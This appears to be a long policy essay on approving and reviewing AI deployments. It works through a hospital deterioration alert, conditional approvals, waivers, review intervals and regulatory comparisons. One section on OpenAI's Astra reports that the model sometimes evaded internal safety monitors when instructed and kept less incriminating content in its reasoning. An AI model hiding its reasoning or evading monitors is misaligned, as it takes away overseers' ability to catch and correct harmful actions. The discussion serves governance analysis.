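The EU AI Act sets retention periods for several kinds of document, but none for a deployer's approval record. Under Article 18, the provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation, quality-management papers and any decisions by outside assessors for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and deployers have the same minimum. These duties will take effect at the same time as the act's other high-risk rules.

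The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for an annual review. If the hospital approved the alert for a year and kept logs for only six months, the records of about 1,200 of the year's 2,400 alerts would be gone by the time the committee met. The hospital should keep the logs until the review that uses them is over. Data protection law may require earlier deletion, and Article 26 of the act lets that law override the six-month minimum. In that case, the hospital could delete patients' identities early and keep the monthly counts.

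The provider's ten-year retention period is also a problem for the hospital because it runs from the date of sale, not the date the system is retired. If a ward uses an alert for eleven years, the maker may have lawfully discarded the original test results by then. The hospital should therefore keep its own copies of whatever the committee relied on. For the approval record itself, a sensible model is the review board rule, which requires boards to keep research records for at least three years after the research ends. A hospital could likewise keep the approval record for as long as the alert is in use and three years more.

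Companies that sign the code of practice must keep records for longer. They must keep descriptions of a model's evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five years. They must also keep track of their key risk decisions and be able to show them to the AI Office on request, but the code sets no retention period for these.

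### Approvals that software can read

A paper record can't stop anyone from running an expired system. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes replacing it with a digitally signed certificate that hospitals, insurers and regulators could check automatically. The certificate would contain the system's scope, any conditions, an expiry date, and whether anyone had revoked it. It would also contain a hash of the evidence, which is a short code calculated from the files. If somebody edited the files, the hash would no longer match. An authority could suspend or revoke the certificate if an incident occurred, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or the evidence turned out to be wrong.

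To get a certificate, a system would need a high enough score from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions, including risk and human control. The scoring is the weakest part of the proposal. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm but approves systems that score at or above a threshold, so a higher risk score would have to mean less risk. Turning a judgment about a ward's staffing into a number would also hide the reasons a later reviewer needs.

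The hash proves only that nobody has changed the file since it was filed. Saparning claims that it would expose fake audits, but a fake report filed on the day of the decision would have a valid hash. The proposal also relies on insurers refusing to cover uncertified systems, and Saparning reports no pilot and names no insurer or regulator that has agreed to take part.

Automatic revocation could do harm in a hospital. If the alert stopped at midnight because a certificate had expired, the ward would lose its warnings, perhaps before anyone had arranged extra manual checks. A hospital can get much of the benefit more simply by storing the approved version and the expiry date as data. A program can then check each night that the running version is the approved one and that the approval hasn't expired, and send a message to the person responsible if either check fails.

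### Whether a frank record is a liability

Lawyers disagree about how much of this an organisation should write down. The best-known argument for fuller records comes from *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated. It followed a 2015 listeria outbreak in Blue Bell's ice cream that killed three people. According to VanHofwegen, a shareholder who inspected the company's books alleged that management had received ten listeria reports in the year before the outbreak, and that the board's minutes never mentioned them. Food Safety News' *The Blue Bell Ice Cream Listeria Outbreak and Its Fallout* (2019) adds that the minutes showed no sign of regular discussion of food safety.

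In June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholder's suit against the directors go ahead, without finding them liable. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains the court's holding that a board's failure to make any effort to stay informed about a compliance issue critical to the business supports an inference that it did not act in good faith. The directors argued that government inspectors already visited the plants, but the court replied that complying with regulations didn't show that the board itself was monitoring safety. A hospital board that pointed to its vendor's certificate might get a similar answer. In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery drew similar inferences from the records of Boeing's board and allowed a comparable claim against its directors to proceed over the two fatal 737 MAX crashes.

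Full minutes also carry risks. Shareholders can search them for warnings that the directors ignored, as well as for risks the directors never discussed. If a patient dies on a night when three nurses were answering false alarms, a recorded dissent that predicted this will probably be the family's strongest evidence. Many company lawyers therefore prefer short minutes that list topics and results. Members who expect a lawyer to read their words may also soften them or keep quiet.

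The danger is real, but short minutes give less protection than they seem to. Blue Bell's listeria reports existed whether or not the minutes mentioned them. In the hospital's case, the trial results, the emails and the nurse's testimony would still exist. The committee's response to the warning is most likely to be missing from short minutes. A full record helps members who weighed the objection and added a condition to deal with it. It does the most damage to a committee that heard the objection and did nothing, and such a committee doesn't seem to deserve the protection of vague minutes.

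The committee's minutes can give the concern, the evidence and the response without quoting every remark, since OHRP and FDA don't expect a transcript even from review boards. The hospital's lawyer can put legal advice in a separate document, where privilege may protect it, and can check whether local law shields any hospital safety records from lawsuits.

Both Delaware cases were about what information reached the board of directors, and neither concerned an AI committee. A hospital could keep excellent committee minutes and still repeat Blue Bell's mistake if its board never heard about the objections. The committee should send the board a short summary of approvals that drew a dissent.

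### A completed record for the hospital alert

The record below gives only roles, but a real one would also give names. The charter in this example blocks a deployment if two members vote against it, so the alert passes. The vote entry includes this rule because the same count would have failed under a charter that required six votes in favour.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Deterioration alert, vendor version 4.2.1. Warns at a score of 0.65 or above. Reads vital signs and laboratory results from the electronic record. |
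| Approved scope | Adults on Ward 4. May message the nurse in charge. May not order tests or change treatment. No other wards. |
| Evidence | Silent trial of version 4.2.1, 1 September to 31 October 2026: 400 alerts, 120 correct (0.30). "Correct" means the patient needed urgent treatment within 24 hours. |
| Known gaps | The trial did not count patients who deteriorated without an alert. The alert rarely fires for patients with paper charts. |
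| Residual risk | About 140 false alarms a month, and an unknown number of missed cases. |
| Attendance | Intensive-care doctor (chair), night nurse, deputy data scientist, patient-safety officer, lawyer, security specialist, patient representative. |
| Recusal | The data scientist, who ran the trial, presented it and left. The deputy voted. |
| Vote, 1 December 2026 | Five for, one against, one abstaining. Two votes against would block. First written vote: four for, two against, one abstaining. The patient-safety officer changed sides after the committee added the staffing condition. The security specialist abstained because the vendor's security report had not arrived. |
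| Reasons | The ward can expect about 60 correct warnings a month, and the rapid-response team can act on them at any hour. With four nurses at night, the ward can handle the false alarms. |
| Dissent (night nurse) | "On nine nights in October one of our four nurses was absent and nobody replaced them. With three nurses, false alarms will take us away from patients we already know are sick, so I would approve the alert for day shifts only." |
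| Conditions | Four nurses on every night shift, with agency cover for absences, because three cannot safely answer the false alarms. Vendor's security report before launch. Count of missed cases by 1 March 2027. |
| What would make this approval unsound | More than two nights in a month with fewer than four nurses. The rapid-response team stops covering nights. The count shows that the alert misses more than half of the patients who deteriorate. |
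| Expiry | 1 December 2027, with a scheduled review on 1 June 2027. |
| Event triggers | A new version, warning score or data source. Serious harm after a missed or unanswered alert. Results outside the limits in the monitoring plan. Any item in the "unsound" field. |
| Person responsible | Ward 4 manager, who may turn the alert off and reports problems to the committee's chair. |
| Risk accepted by | Chief medical officer, 2 December 2026: "I accept about 140 false alarms a month, and a number of missed cases that we have not yet measured." |

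## Approving with conditions

The hospital's approval record lists three conditions: four nurses on every night shift, the vendor's security report before the alert launches, and a count of missed cases by 1 March 2027. All three are in the same field, but they work differently. If the security report never arrives, the alert never starts. If a night nurse calls in sick in February, the alert is already running, and the record has no instructions for that night. If 1 March passes without a count, nothing happens, because the committee set no consequence for missing the date.

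### Requirements, limits and waivers

Committees tend to use the word "condition" for four different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example for the alert | Who checks it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement before launch | Vendor's security report | A person the committee names, with the expertise to judge it | The alert doesn't start. |
| Requirement during use | Four nurses on every night shift | Someone who sees the rota every day | Staff follow the fallback in the record, and repeated failures go to the committee. |
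| Limit on scope or duration | Ward 4 only, until 1 December 2027 | IT staff, from the software's settings | Use outside the limit has no approval and must stop. |
| Waiver | Launch without a test that hospital policy requires | An official, on a fixed date | The requirement applies again, and the hospital meets it or turns the alert off. |

A condition that must be met before launch is the easiest to enforce, because the managers who want the alert have a reason to meet it. They lose that reason once the alert is running, so someone has to keep checking any continuing condition for as long as the hospital uses the system. Preferably, this is someone who would not have to report their own failure. Ward 4's manager is responsible for the alert and probably also for finding the fourth nurse, so the staffing office should count the nights without one.

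The record should also state whether the alert stays on when only three nurses are working at night. Turning it off would spare them the false alarms, but the ward would miss about one correct warning, and three nurses have little time for extra checks by hand. Neither option is good, but the committee can weigh them better in a meeting than a tired nurse can during the shift.

Limits on scope and duration need less attention because software settings can enforce most of them. Waivers need the most because they remove a protection and are easy to disguise. If the committee had let the alert start without the security report and written "report to follow" in the minutes, it would have waived the hospital's security requirement, though it might have called this a condition. A waiver should have a reason, an end date and the signature of someone with the power to grant it, all of which that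 note would have lacked.

### When to attach a condition and when to postpone

Research ethics has the clearest test for a proper condition. Under *Approval of Research with Conditions* (2010), guidance from the US health department's Office for Human Research Protections, a review board may approve a study with conditions only if it can already make every finding the rules require, assuming the investigator meets the conditions. These findings include that the study minimises risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. If the board can't make all of them, it must reject the study or postpone its decision. The guidance predates the current research rules, but the office says it still reflects its general thinking.

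Two of the office's examples concern the same study, in which aspirin might increase the risk of bleeding. If the board asks whether the investigator will exclude people who took aspirin in the previous 14 days, it has to wait for the answer, because the answer affects how dangerous the study is. If the board instead tells the investigator to exclude them, it can approve the study at once. An administrator with no medical training can then check that the new wording is in the protocol.

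Now suppose the hospital's committee votes to let the alert launch "once bias testing is complete". Meeting this condition shows only that somebody ran the test. The test might show that the alert catches seven in ten deteriorating patients overall but only three in ten of those over 85, and the alert would still go live. That result could change members' votes, so the committee should postpone its decision until it has the result.

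One of the conditions in the hospital's own record fails the same test. The committee asked for the vendor's security report before launch, but a report describing a serious, unrepaired flaw would meet that condition. The security specialist abstained because the report hadn't arrived, and that concern was reasonable. The committee could have approved the alert on the condition that the report show, in the specialist's judgment, no serious unrepaired flaw.

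The count of missed cases is easier to defend. Nurses go on checking patients as they did before, so a patient whom the alert misses should be no worse off than without it, and the committee could approve the alert before it had the number. (This stops being true if nurses come to rely on the alert and check less often, which is a good reason to want the count by March.)

A committee can often fix an improper condition by stating the result it needs. HHS lets boards require even substantive changes if the boards set clear parameters for those changes. The hospital could require a test in which the alert catches at least half of the deteriorating patients in each of several named groups. It would also have to specify how many deteriorating patients to include from each group. An alert whose true catch rate in a group is only 30% would pass a test on ten such patients about 15% of the time,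 but would almost never pass a test on 100. An alert with a true rate of 60% would fail the larger test only about 2% of the time.

Choosing the pass mark is harder. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, use the term "unclaimed decision" for a choice about a threshold, purpose or population that nobody takes responsibility for justifying to the people it affects. They want patients and frontline staff to have a say before an institution fixes the conditions of use. They acknowledge that this proposal still needs evaluation, but it fits a figure like "at least half" well. A data scientist could type that figure into a draft without noticing that it determines how many elderly patients the alert may miss. The committee isn't ready to approve the system until its members can agree on a figure.

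The test also depends on a list of required findings. Research boards get theirs from federal rules, while an AI committee has to write its own. The hospital's list might include findings that the ward can handle the false alarms and that no group of patients gets much worse service. Without such a list, members can't tell whether a missing document is a detail or a reason to wait.

### Who checks, and when the approval begins

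HHS requires boards to make checking the conditions part of the approval, and recommends choosing a checker suited to the task. An administrator can confirm that a letter has arrived or that a form contains the exact words the board dictated. A check that takes judgment, such as whether a form describes a drug's risks accurately, should go to a board member or consultant who knows the subject. The checker doesn't need to belong to the board, because the board has already made the decision.

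A study's first approval takes effect on the day the checker accepts the evidence, and nobody may start the study before then. If the checker isn't satisfied, the investigator can send more material or propose a different study. HHS recommends that they take any disagreement to the chair or the full board.

On this model, the ward still can't switch the system on after the committee votes on 1 December and the chief medical officer signs on 2 December. If the security specialist accepts the vendor's report on 18 January, the approval begins that day, and the record should show that date next to the date of the vote. The committee should also set a deadline, after which the whole proposal goes back if any condition is still unmet. Otherwise the vendor could deliver its report the following October, and the ward would launch on year-old results from the silent trial.

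People may also want to change a proposal before its conditions are met. HHS has boards treat this like any other change to an approved study. Spelling corrections need no review, one experienced member can approve a minor change but the other members must be told, and anything larger goes back to a full meeting. The hospital would have to decide which level of review applies if the vendor fixed a security flaw by replacing version 4.2.1, since the committee's evidence comes from that version.

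### Approving part of a proposal

While approval is postponed, Ward 4 misses about 60 correct warnings a month. The committee can often avoid some of this loss by approving a smaller proposal.

HHS describes a study that would enrol people aged 12 to 65, including pregnant women, although the investigator hasn't provided enough information about children or pregnancy. The board can approve the study for other adults and postpone its decision on children and pregnant women. But the smaller study has to meet every criterion by itself, so the board can't approve a weak first stage in the hope that a later one will justify it.

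Duke Health's staged reviews make this division routine, because its committee never has to approve general use on the promise of later evidence. Under such a procedure, a committee would approve a silent trial and use the results to test for bias, so it would not need to write "launch once bias testing is complete". However, a useful tool has to wait for three decisions, so a hospital might want fewer stages for software that can do little harm.

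Partial approval also works for something already under way. When a board renews a study, it can let current participants continue but bar new ones until a checker has seen a revised protocol. HHS advises boards to specify which activities may continue in the meantime. A hospital could likewise keep the alert in wards that already use it, but not add it to others until the training materials were up to date.

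### OpenAI's choices, and the release of Astra

After reading the internal report on a model's safeguards, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other deployment conditions or stronger safeguards. Asking for more evaluation in effect postpones the decision. The third option is closer to a conditional approval, because the group has to identify measures that would reduce the risk far enough. OpenAI also requires a way to measure each safeguard and a threshold for it to reach, much like the parameters that review boards set.

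The list doesn't include outright refusal, although the company's leadership can still decide not to deploy. The group is also supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can. That makes more sense for a model with a problem engineers can fix than for one the company shouldn't release at all.

On 1 September 2026, after a pause in some of Astra's training, OpenAI designated the model as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026). No earlier OpenAI model had received that label. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said in the same post that it considered the safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later.

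Some of those safeguards had to be ready before launch. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private firms looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met the company's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI found new workarounds in its own searches and added protections against them.

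Other safeguards apply while people use the model. A monitoring system checks Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can pause or end a task. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests.

OpenAI also limited the scope of the release. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On one kind of advanced security task, Astra completed 2.4% without Daybreak Blue access and 92% with it. Individual members who don't turn on extra account security get standard access. This is a good way to handle a failed condition, because the user loses only the part of the service that the condition protects.

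The release seems to pass the 2010 test in form, because OpenAI had built and tested the main safeguards before deciding they were sufficient. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge the standard it applied. OpenAI announced the 91.5% without saying what figure would have been too low, and its 2025 framework gives example safeguards only for High capability, the level below Critical. The company has said that the internal safeguards report informed both the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. That leaves open whether the group asked for the limit on cybersecurity work or the company had already planned it.

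The monitoring is probably the weakest of these conditions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and includes less incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions in the tests, so the monitors may have less to catch. Still, enforcing a requirement during use depends on a reliable check, and this one became less reliable with Astra.

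OpenAI disclosed that the monitor's coverage also has gaps. For some requests made through OpenAI's programming interface, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation, and a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

Strict conditions also burden legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and planned to adjust them later. Starting with strict conditions and loosening them later seems right, since users who depend on a loose rule will resist a tighter one.

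### Waivers in US federal agencies

Under M-25-21, an agency's Chief AI Officer both grants waivers and recertifies them each year. The person who reassesses a waiver is therefore usually the one who granted it, and may be slow to admit that the reasons for it no longer apply.

Public disclosure lets outsiders check waivers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report their waivers alongside their annual inventory of AI uses, and Hunton notes that they must also publish each waiver with a justification. Agencies can also set stricter rules for themselves. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives lets its Chief AI Officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination.

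The small number of waivers is hard to interpret. FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* lists the Labor Department, NASA and the State Department among the agencies that met the April 2026 deadline, but others reclassified some uses or still had work to do. Few waivers could mean that most agencies comply, that they reclassify uses that don't comply, or that some continue without the required practices or a waiver.

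A hospital that copies the federal rule could improve on it by having someone other than the original signer renew each waiver. Its charter should also list the requirements that nobody can waive. Liu and Liu argue that a majority cannot waive safety obligations or protections against discrimination. On that view, the hospital shouldn't run an alert that it knows works badly for one group of patients, even if the committee approves it seven to none.

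### Three conditions for extending the hospital alert

Suppose the count of missed cases arrives on time and shows that the alert misses fewer than half of the patients who deteriorate. In March 2027 the managers ask to extend the alert from Ward 4 to all twelve adult wards. The committee still lacks reliable results for separate groups of patients. A group with a tenth of the silent trial's alerts had only about 40. The margin of error on so few is about 0.14, so the committee could detect only a very large gap.

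The committee approves three more wards and postpones its decision on the other eight. If each ward produces 200 alerts a month, the four wards will produce 2,400 in three months. About 240 of those would concern the same group, which would reduce the margin to about 0.06. Ward 4 alone would take a year to produce as many.

Conditional approval is a proper decision only if the committee would accept the alert on the three new wards even if it never reached the other eight. The committee could accept that here, provided the early results show no large gap between groups and nurses keep up their usual checks. If the committee had no results by group, it should postpone the three wards as well. The new wards also need the same night staffing as Ward 4, and the chief medical officer has to accept about 420 more false alarms a month.

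| Condition | Owner | Evidence and checker | Date | If unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a new ward launches, all its permanent nurses complete the training and answer a practice alert. | Manager of that ward | The committee's administrator compares the training list with the April rota. | 24 March 2027, for launch on 1 April | That ward doesn't launch. The others may. |
| The alert runs on four wards only, until the committee has reviewed the results for each patient group and voted on the other eight. | Data scientist | Correct alerts and missed cases from April to June, by age, sex, ethnicity and first language. The deputy data scientist repeats the calculation. | Results by 16 July 2027, vote by 30 July | The alert stays on four wards. |
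| Approval for the three new wards expires after six months. | Committee chair | The minutes show a new vote, based on results since launch. IT staff check the settings against it. | Vote by 3 September 2027, expiry at noon on 1 October | The alert goes off on the three wards, and staff begin extra checks by hand. |

The training condition can miss agency nurses. The hospital uses them to cover absences, and one who first arrives in May won't appear on the April rota. The committee also needs a requirement that applies while the system is in use, such as at least one trained nurse on every shift, which the staffing office can check along with the number of nurses.

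The alert stays limited to four wards only because the condition says the committee must have "voted". If it said "reviewed", the condition would repeat the mistake about bias testing, because the alert could spread once the committee had looked at the results, even if they were bad. If the data scientist missed the July deadline, no more patients would be put at risk, but the other eight wards would have to wait longer for the alert.

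The approval ends on its expiry date unless the people who want to keep the alert win a new vote, so nobody has to prove that the alert did harm. If the approval ends, Ward 4 keeps its separate approval until December, but the three new wards would together lose about 180 correct warnings a month. The vote is due four weeks before the expiry date to give the wards time to find staff for the extra checks.

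## Setting review dates and deciding which changes reopen an approval

On the three wards that get the hospital's alert in April 2027, approval ends at noon on 1 October unless the committee votes to renew it, so the alert shuts off if nobody acts. The committee could instead have let the alert run until somebody persuaded the members to remove it. It might meet on the same day and look at the same figures under either rule, but without an expiry date the alert would stay on if nobody acted.

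### Approvals that lapse and approvals that continue

An expiry date puts the burden of proof on the people who usually have the evidence. Ward managers and the vendor hold the alert counts, while a nurse with doubts would have to ask for them. Expiry dates matter most when failures are hard to see. If false alarms doubled, nurses would notice within days and complain, so someone would soon challenge even an approval with no end date. But if the alert began to miss more patients, probably nobody would complain, because the ward wouldn't know that an alert should have fired.

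The main drawback is that three wards could lose their warnings for a reason unrelated to safety, such as the chair falling ill before the September vote. Severe automatic consequences can also distort the review. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes this at Anthropic, where an earlier policy would in effect have required the company to slow or pause development if a model crossed certain capability thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" within the company to find that its models had not crossed them, though in Karnofsky's view the company made no unreasonable calls. Karnofsky led the rewrite of that policy and is defending the looser version, so the account isn't neutral. But a hospital committee would probably feel the same pressure if rejecting a popular tool meant removing it overnight.

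Research ethics rules in the US set a softer deadline. If a review board doesn't renew a study in time, the approval expires automatically and the researchers can't enrol anyone new, but people already in the study may continue if stopping would be against their interests. The hospital could similarly bar more wards from starting the alert after the expiry date, but let the chief medical officer keep it on for 30 days in wards that already use it. The officer should have to give written reasons and be allowed only one extension, because repeated extensions could prolong the approval indefinitely.

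For a low-risk tool whose users would notice a failure at once, such as dictation software, an approval without an end date takes less work and adds little risk. The alert should keep its expiry date at least until the hospital routinely counts missed cases.

### How long to wait between reviews

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its first policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a trained model. In October 2024, Anthropic extended this interval to six months after finding that the shorter one pushed teams to run evaluations frequently when they could have been testing more thoroughly or improving their methods.

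Since July 2026, each Risk Report has described Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to work in last-minute changes. However, if Anthropic loosened a safeguard the day after that date and published the next report six months after the first, the change might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months. Anthropic also publishes analyses between reports, but only for a more capable or riskier model, not for a changed safeguard.

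If Anthropic started using a model internally between reports, and the model is one that a report must cover, the company must also discuss in its next report whether that decision still seems reasonable given what it has learned since. The hospital could use its June review to reconsider the chief medical officer's acceptance of 140 false alarms a month in the same way. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

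Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the model reports for its most capable frontier models that are subject to the EU AI Act. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

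The exception for unchanged capabilities would be too broad by itself, because a model can become riskier without becoming more capable, for example when OpenAI builds it into more of its systems. OpenAI covers that case with its general rule on updating a report when the grounds for accepting the risk weaken. The exception for an imminent replacement saves work on a model that will soon be out of date, but the older model may stay in use for a long time, and the replacement may never arrive. In September, for example, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. A hospital that adopts this exception should cancel it if the new version isn't running by the planned date.

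US research review boards traditionally reviewed every study at least once a year, and riskier studies more often. The 2018 revision of the federal research rules dropped the yearly review for studies eligible for expedited review, and for studies whose only remaining work is analysing data or collecting results from patients' ordinary care. A board can still review such a study every year, but it has to record why. Researchers still need approval before they change anything, unless they must act at once to protect a participant.

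A committee can estimate a sensible interval between reviews. Suppose a review costs *c*, the system fails unnoticed λ times a year on average, and each failure costs *h* a year until someone finds it. If reviews are *T* years apart and always catch the failure, a failure lasts *T*/2 years on average. The yearly cost is then about *c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/(λ*h*)).

For the alert, suppose a review takes 40 hours of staff time, a failure occurs every five years, and each failure adds 100 false alarms a month that each waste half an hour. Then *c* = 40, λ = 0.2 and *h* = 600 hours a year, so *T* is about 0.82 years, or ten months. If a failure did four times as much damage, the square root in the formula would only halve the interval, to about five months, so a committee that reviews its riskiest systems every month may be reviewing them too often. The formula is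 least reliable where the stakes are highest, because a missed patient is hard to convert into staff hours and a review doesn't always find the fault, so it is more useful for ranking systems than for setting a date.

### Why US bank regulators dropped the yearly review

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, told banks to review every model at least annually to determine whether it was working as intended and whether the bank's existing checks were sufficient. A full validation is a much larger task that re-examines the model's design, data and results. The guidance called it good practice to repeat this at "some fixed interval" but did not specify how long.

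Some banks, even small, simple ones, had run full validations of their models every year whether or not their risks justified it, according to *Model Risk Management* (2025), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC told banks with up to $30 billion in assets that they didn't have to validate models annually, and that it would not mark a bank down solely for how often it validated them, provided the bank's choice was reasonable.

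A hospital can avoid the same confusion by recording when each review is due and how thorough it should be. The alert's June review might take an hour and cover the monthly counts and night staffing, while the December renewal would repeat the accuracy test.

Under SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, the Federal Reserve expects the timing and depth of validation to vary with a model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and the limits of the data. The guidance sets no interval. For a model that a bank considers immaterial, it may be enough to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. A bank that wants to use a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis of the new use and check whether its existing controls still fit.

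Under the new guidance, banks can spend more of their effort on the models that could do the most damage, but auditors can no longer object simply because a yearly review is late. If a bank goes 14 months without reviewing a model, the auditor has to argue that 14 months is too long for that particular model, and the manager who chose the interval can dispute this. A bank that drops the fixed yearly schedule should therefore record its reasons for each interval, as review boards must when they keep a yearly review that the rules no longer require.

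SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". That is a fair reason for regulators to avoid detailed rules, but also for banks to review those systems more often. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about agents for themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance, said that regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

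In November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners that mainly covers generative systems and agents. (The agency now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence," following an executive order.) According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks. A bank that lets an agent handle payments still has to choose its own review interval.

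### When the reviews don't fit the calendar

Review intervals that are sensible for each system can add up to more reviews than a committee can complete. Suppose the hospital eventually has 60 approved systems and reviews 10 quarterly, 20 half-yearly and 30 yearly. That makes 40 + 40 + 30 = 110 reviews a year. A committee that meets twelve times a year and gets through six items per meeting can complete 72, leaving 38 undone even if it considers no new proposals or incidents.

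If the approvals expire, this backlog would shut down systems that nobody has found fault with. If the approvals continue by default, the systems would keep running without review, and people might not notice the backlog until something went wrong. The hospital has several ways to reduce the backlog.

| Remedy | Committee reviews due | Committee capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the quarterly systems half-yearly and the half-yearly ones yearly | 70 | 72 | A hidden fault in the ten riskiest systems runs for three months on average, up from six weeks. |
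| Let one experienced member do all the yearly reviews and every second half-yearly one | 60 | 72 | One person does 50 reviews a year, and may miss what a colleague would catch. |
| Hold 19 meetings a year | 110 | 114 | Seven more meetings. With two hours of reading and two of discussion for each of seven members, that is 196 hours. |
| Take ten items per meeting | 110 | 120 | In a two-hour meeting, each item gets 12 minutes, down from 20. |

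Taking more items per meeting is probably the worst remedy, though it is the most tempting because it appears to need no extra resources. Members with 12 minutes for each system will mostly approve whatever the summary recommends.

It is usually better to delegate a renewal review to one member than to have the full committee do it. One person who spends an afternoon with the logs may well find more flaws than seven who skim a summary, although seven would find more if each put in the same effort. As in expedited ethics review, only the full committee should be able to refuse a renewal.

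The hospital could also retire systems. Removing one that needs quarterly reviews saves four reviews a year. Expiry dates help because managers may not bother to ask to renew approval for a tool that few people use. The hospital should also spread out the expiry dates, because if all 30 yearly approvals expire in December, the committee will be overloaded that month even if its yearly total is manageable.

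Delegation leaves the committee 12 free places a year, one per meeting. If each of the 60 systems had just one change a year that needed a vote, the committee would be 48 places short again, so it has to decide which changes to vote on.

### Reviews by date and by event

US federal agencies face a similar problem with computer security. A senior official must authorise each system to operate, traditionally for a fixed term. SP 800-37, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised in 2018, lets an agency replace the fixed term with "ongoing authorisation" once it monitors the system's safeguards well enough.

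The official then reviews the system at a frequency the agency sets (time-driven reviews) and after events such as a new threat, a rise in the number of weaknesses found, or a significant change to the system or its surroundings (event-driven reviews). NIST defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. If the official has to authorise the system again, the agency should concentrate on the safeguards the change affects and reuse earlier results for the rest.

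Two features of this arrangement would suit the hospital. First, an agency has to show that its monitoring works before it can drop the end date. Without that rule, an organisation short of time will be inclined to drop the date first and promise the monitoring later. Second, a change of authorising official triggers a review. If the chief medical officer leaves in August, the successor will not have accepted 140 false alarms a month, and should look at the record and either sign it or send the alert back to the committee.

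### Which changes reopen the approval

The committee can use the approval record to test whether an approval still holds. Someone checks whether each entry is still true and whether the evidence still describes the system on the ward. If either check fails, someone has to decide again whether to approve the system, though this needn't always be the full committee.

A new model version fails the test because the hospital tested only version 4.2.1. Repeating the two-month silent trial for every update would be slow, but the hospital can run both versions on the same month of stored records. Suppose the old version gives 200 alerts and the new one gives 210, with 190 in common. Staff need to check only the 20 new alerts and the ten that disappeared. If eight of the new alerts and two of the lost ones are correct, the number of correct alerts rises from 60 out of 200 (0.30) to 66 out of 210 (0.31).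 The data scientist could approve that update and inform the committee.

A new purpose can make the old evidence irrelevant even if the software stays the same. Suppose managers notice that patients with very low scores tend to recover, and start using those scores to decide who can go home early. The version, ward and patients are still the ones approved, but the trial measured only what happened after high scores. A patient whom the alert misses would now be sent home early, as well as going without a warning. This use needs a new proposal and a new trial.

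New kinds of patients are harder to notice when they come to Ward 4 than when a manager asks to put the alert on another ward. If the hospital closed its surgical unit and sent the patients to Ward 4, the recorded scope, "adults on Ward 4", would still be accurate, but the trial would have included few people recovering from operations. The record should therefore describe the ward's usual patients, for instance by age and reason for admission, so that somebody can notice when the mix changes.

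A new data source can reopen an approval even when it is an improvement. The alert rarely fires for patients with paper charts. If a quarter of Ward 4's patients have them and the hospital moves those patients to electronic charts, the alert might give about 267 warnings a month, up from 200. About 80 would be correct, 20 more than before, and 187 would be false. The committee would probably welcome the extra correct warnings and the end of a known gap in the alert's coverage. But the chief medical officer accepted 140 false alarms a month, and four nurses might find five a night harder to manage than three a night.

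Wider permissions increase the harm an error can do, even if errors are no more common. If the alert could order blood tests, about 140 patients a month might have blood taken because of a false alarm. In its framework for examiners, the OCC similarly suggests that banks may classify risk by the possible consequences, the system's authority and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. SR 26-2 would not cover that simple agent, because it excludes both AI agents and software that only follows fixed rules.

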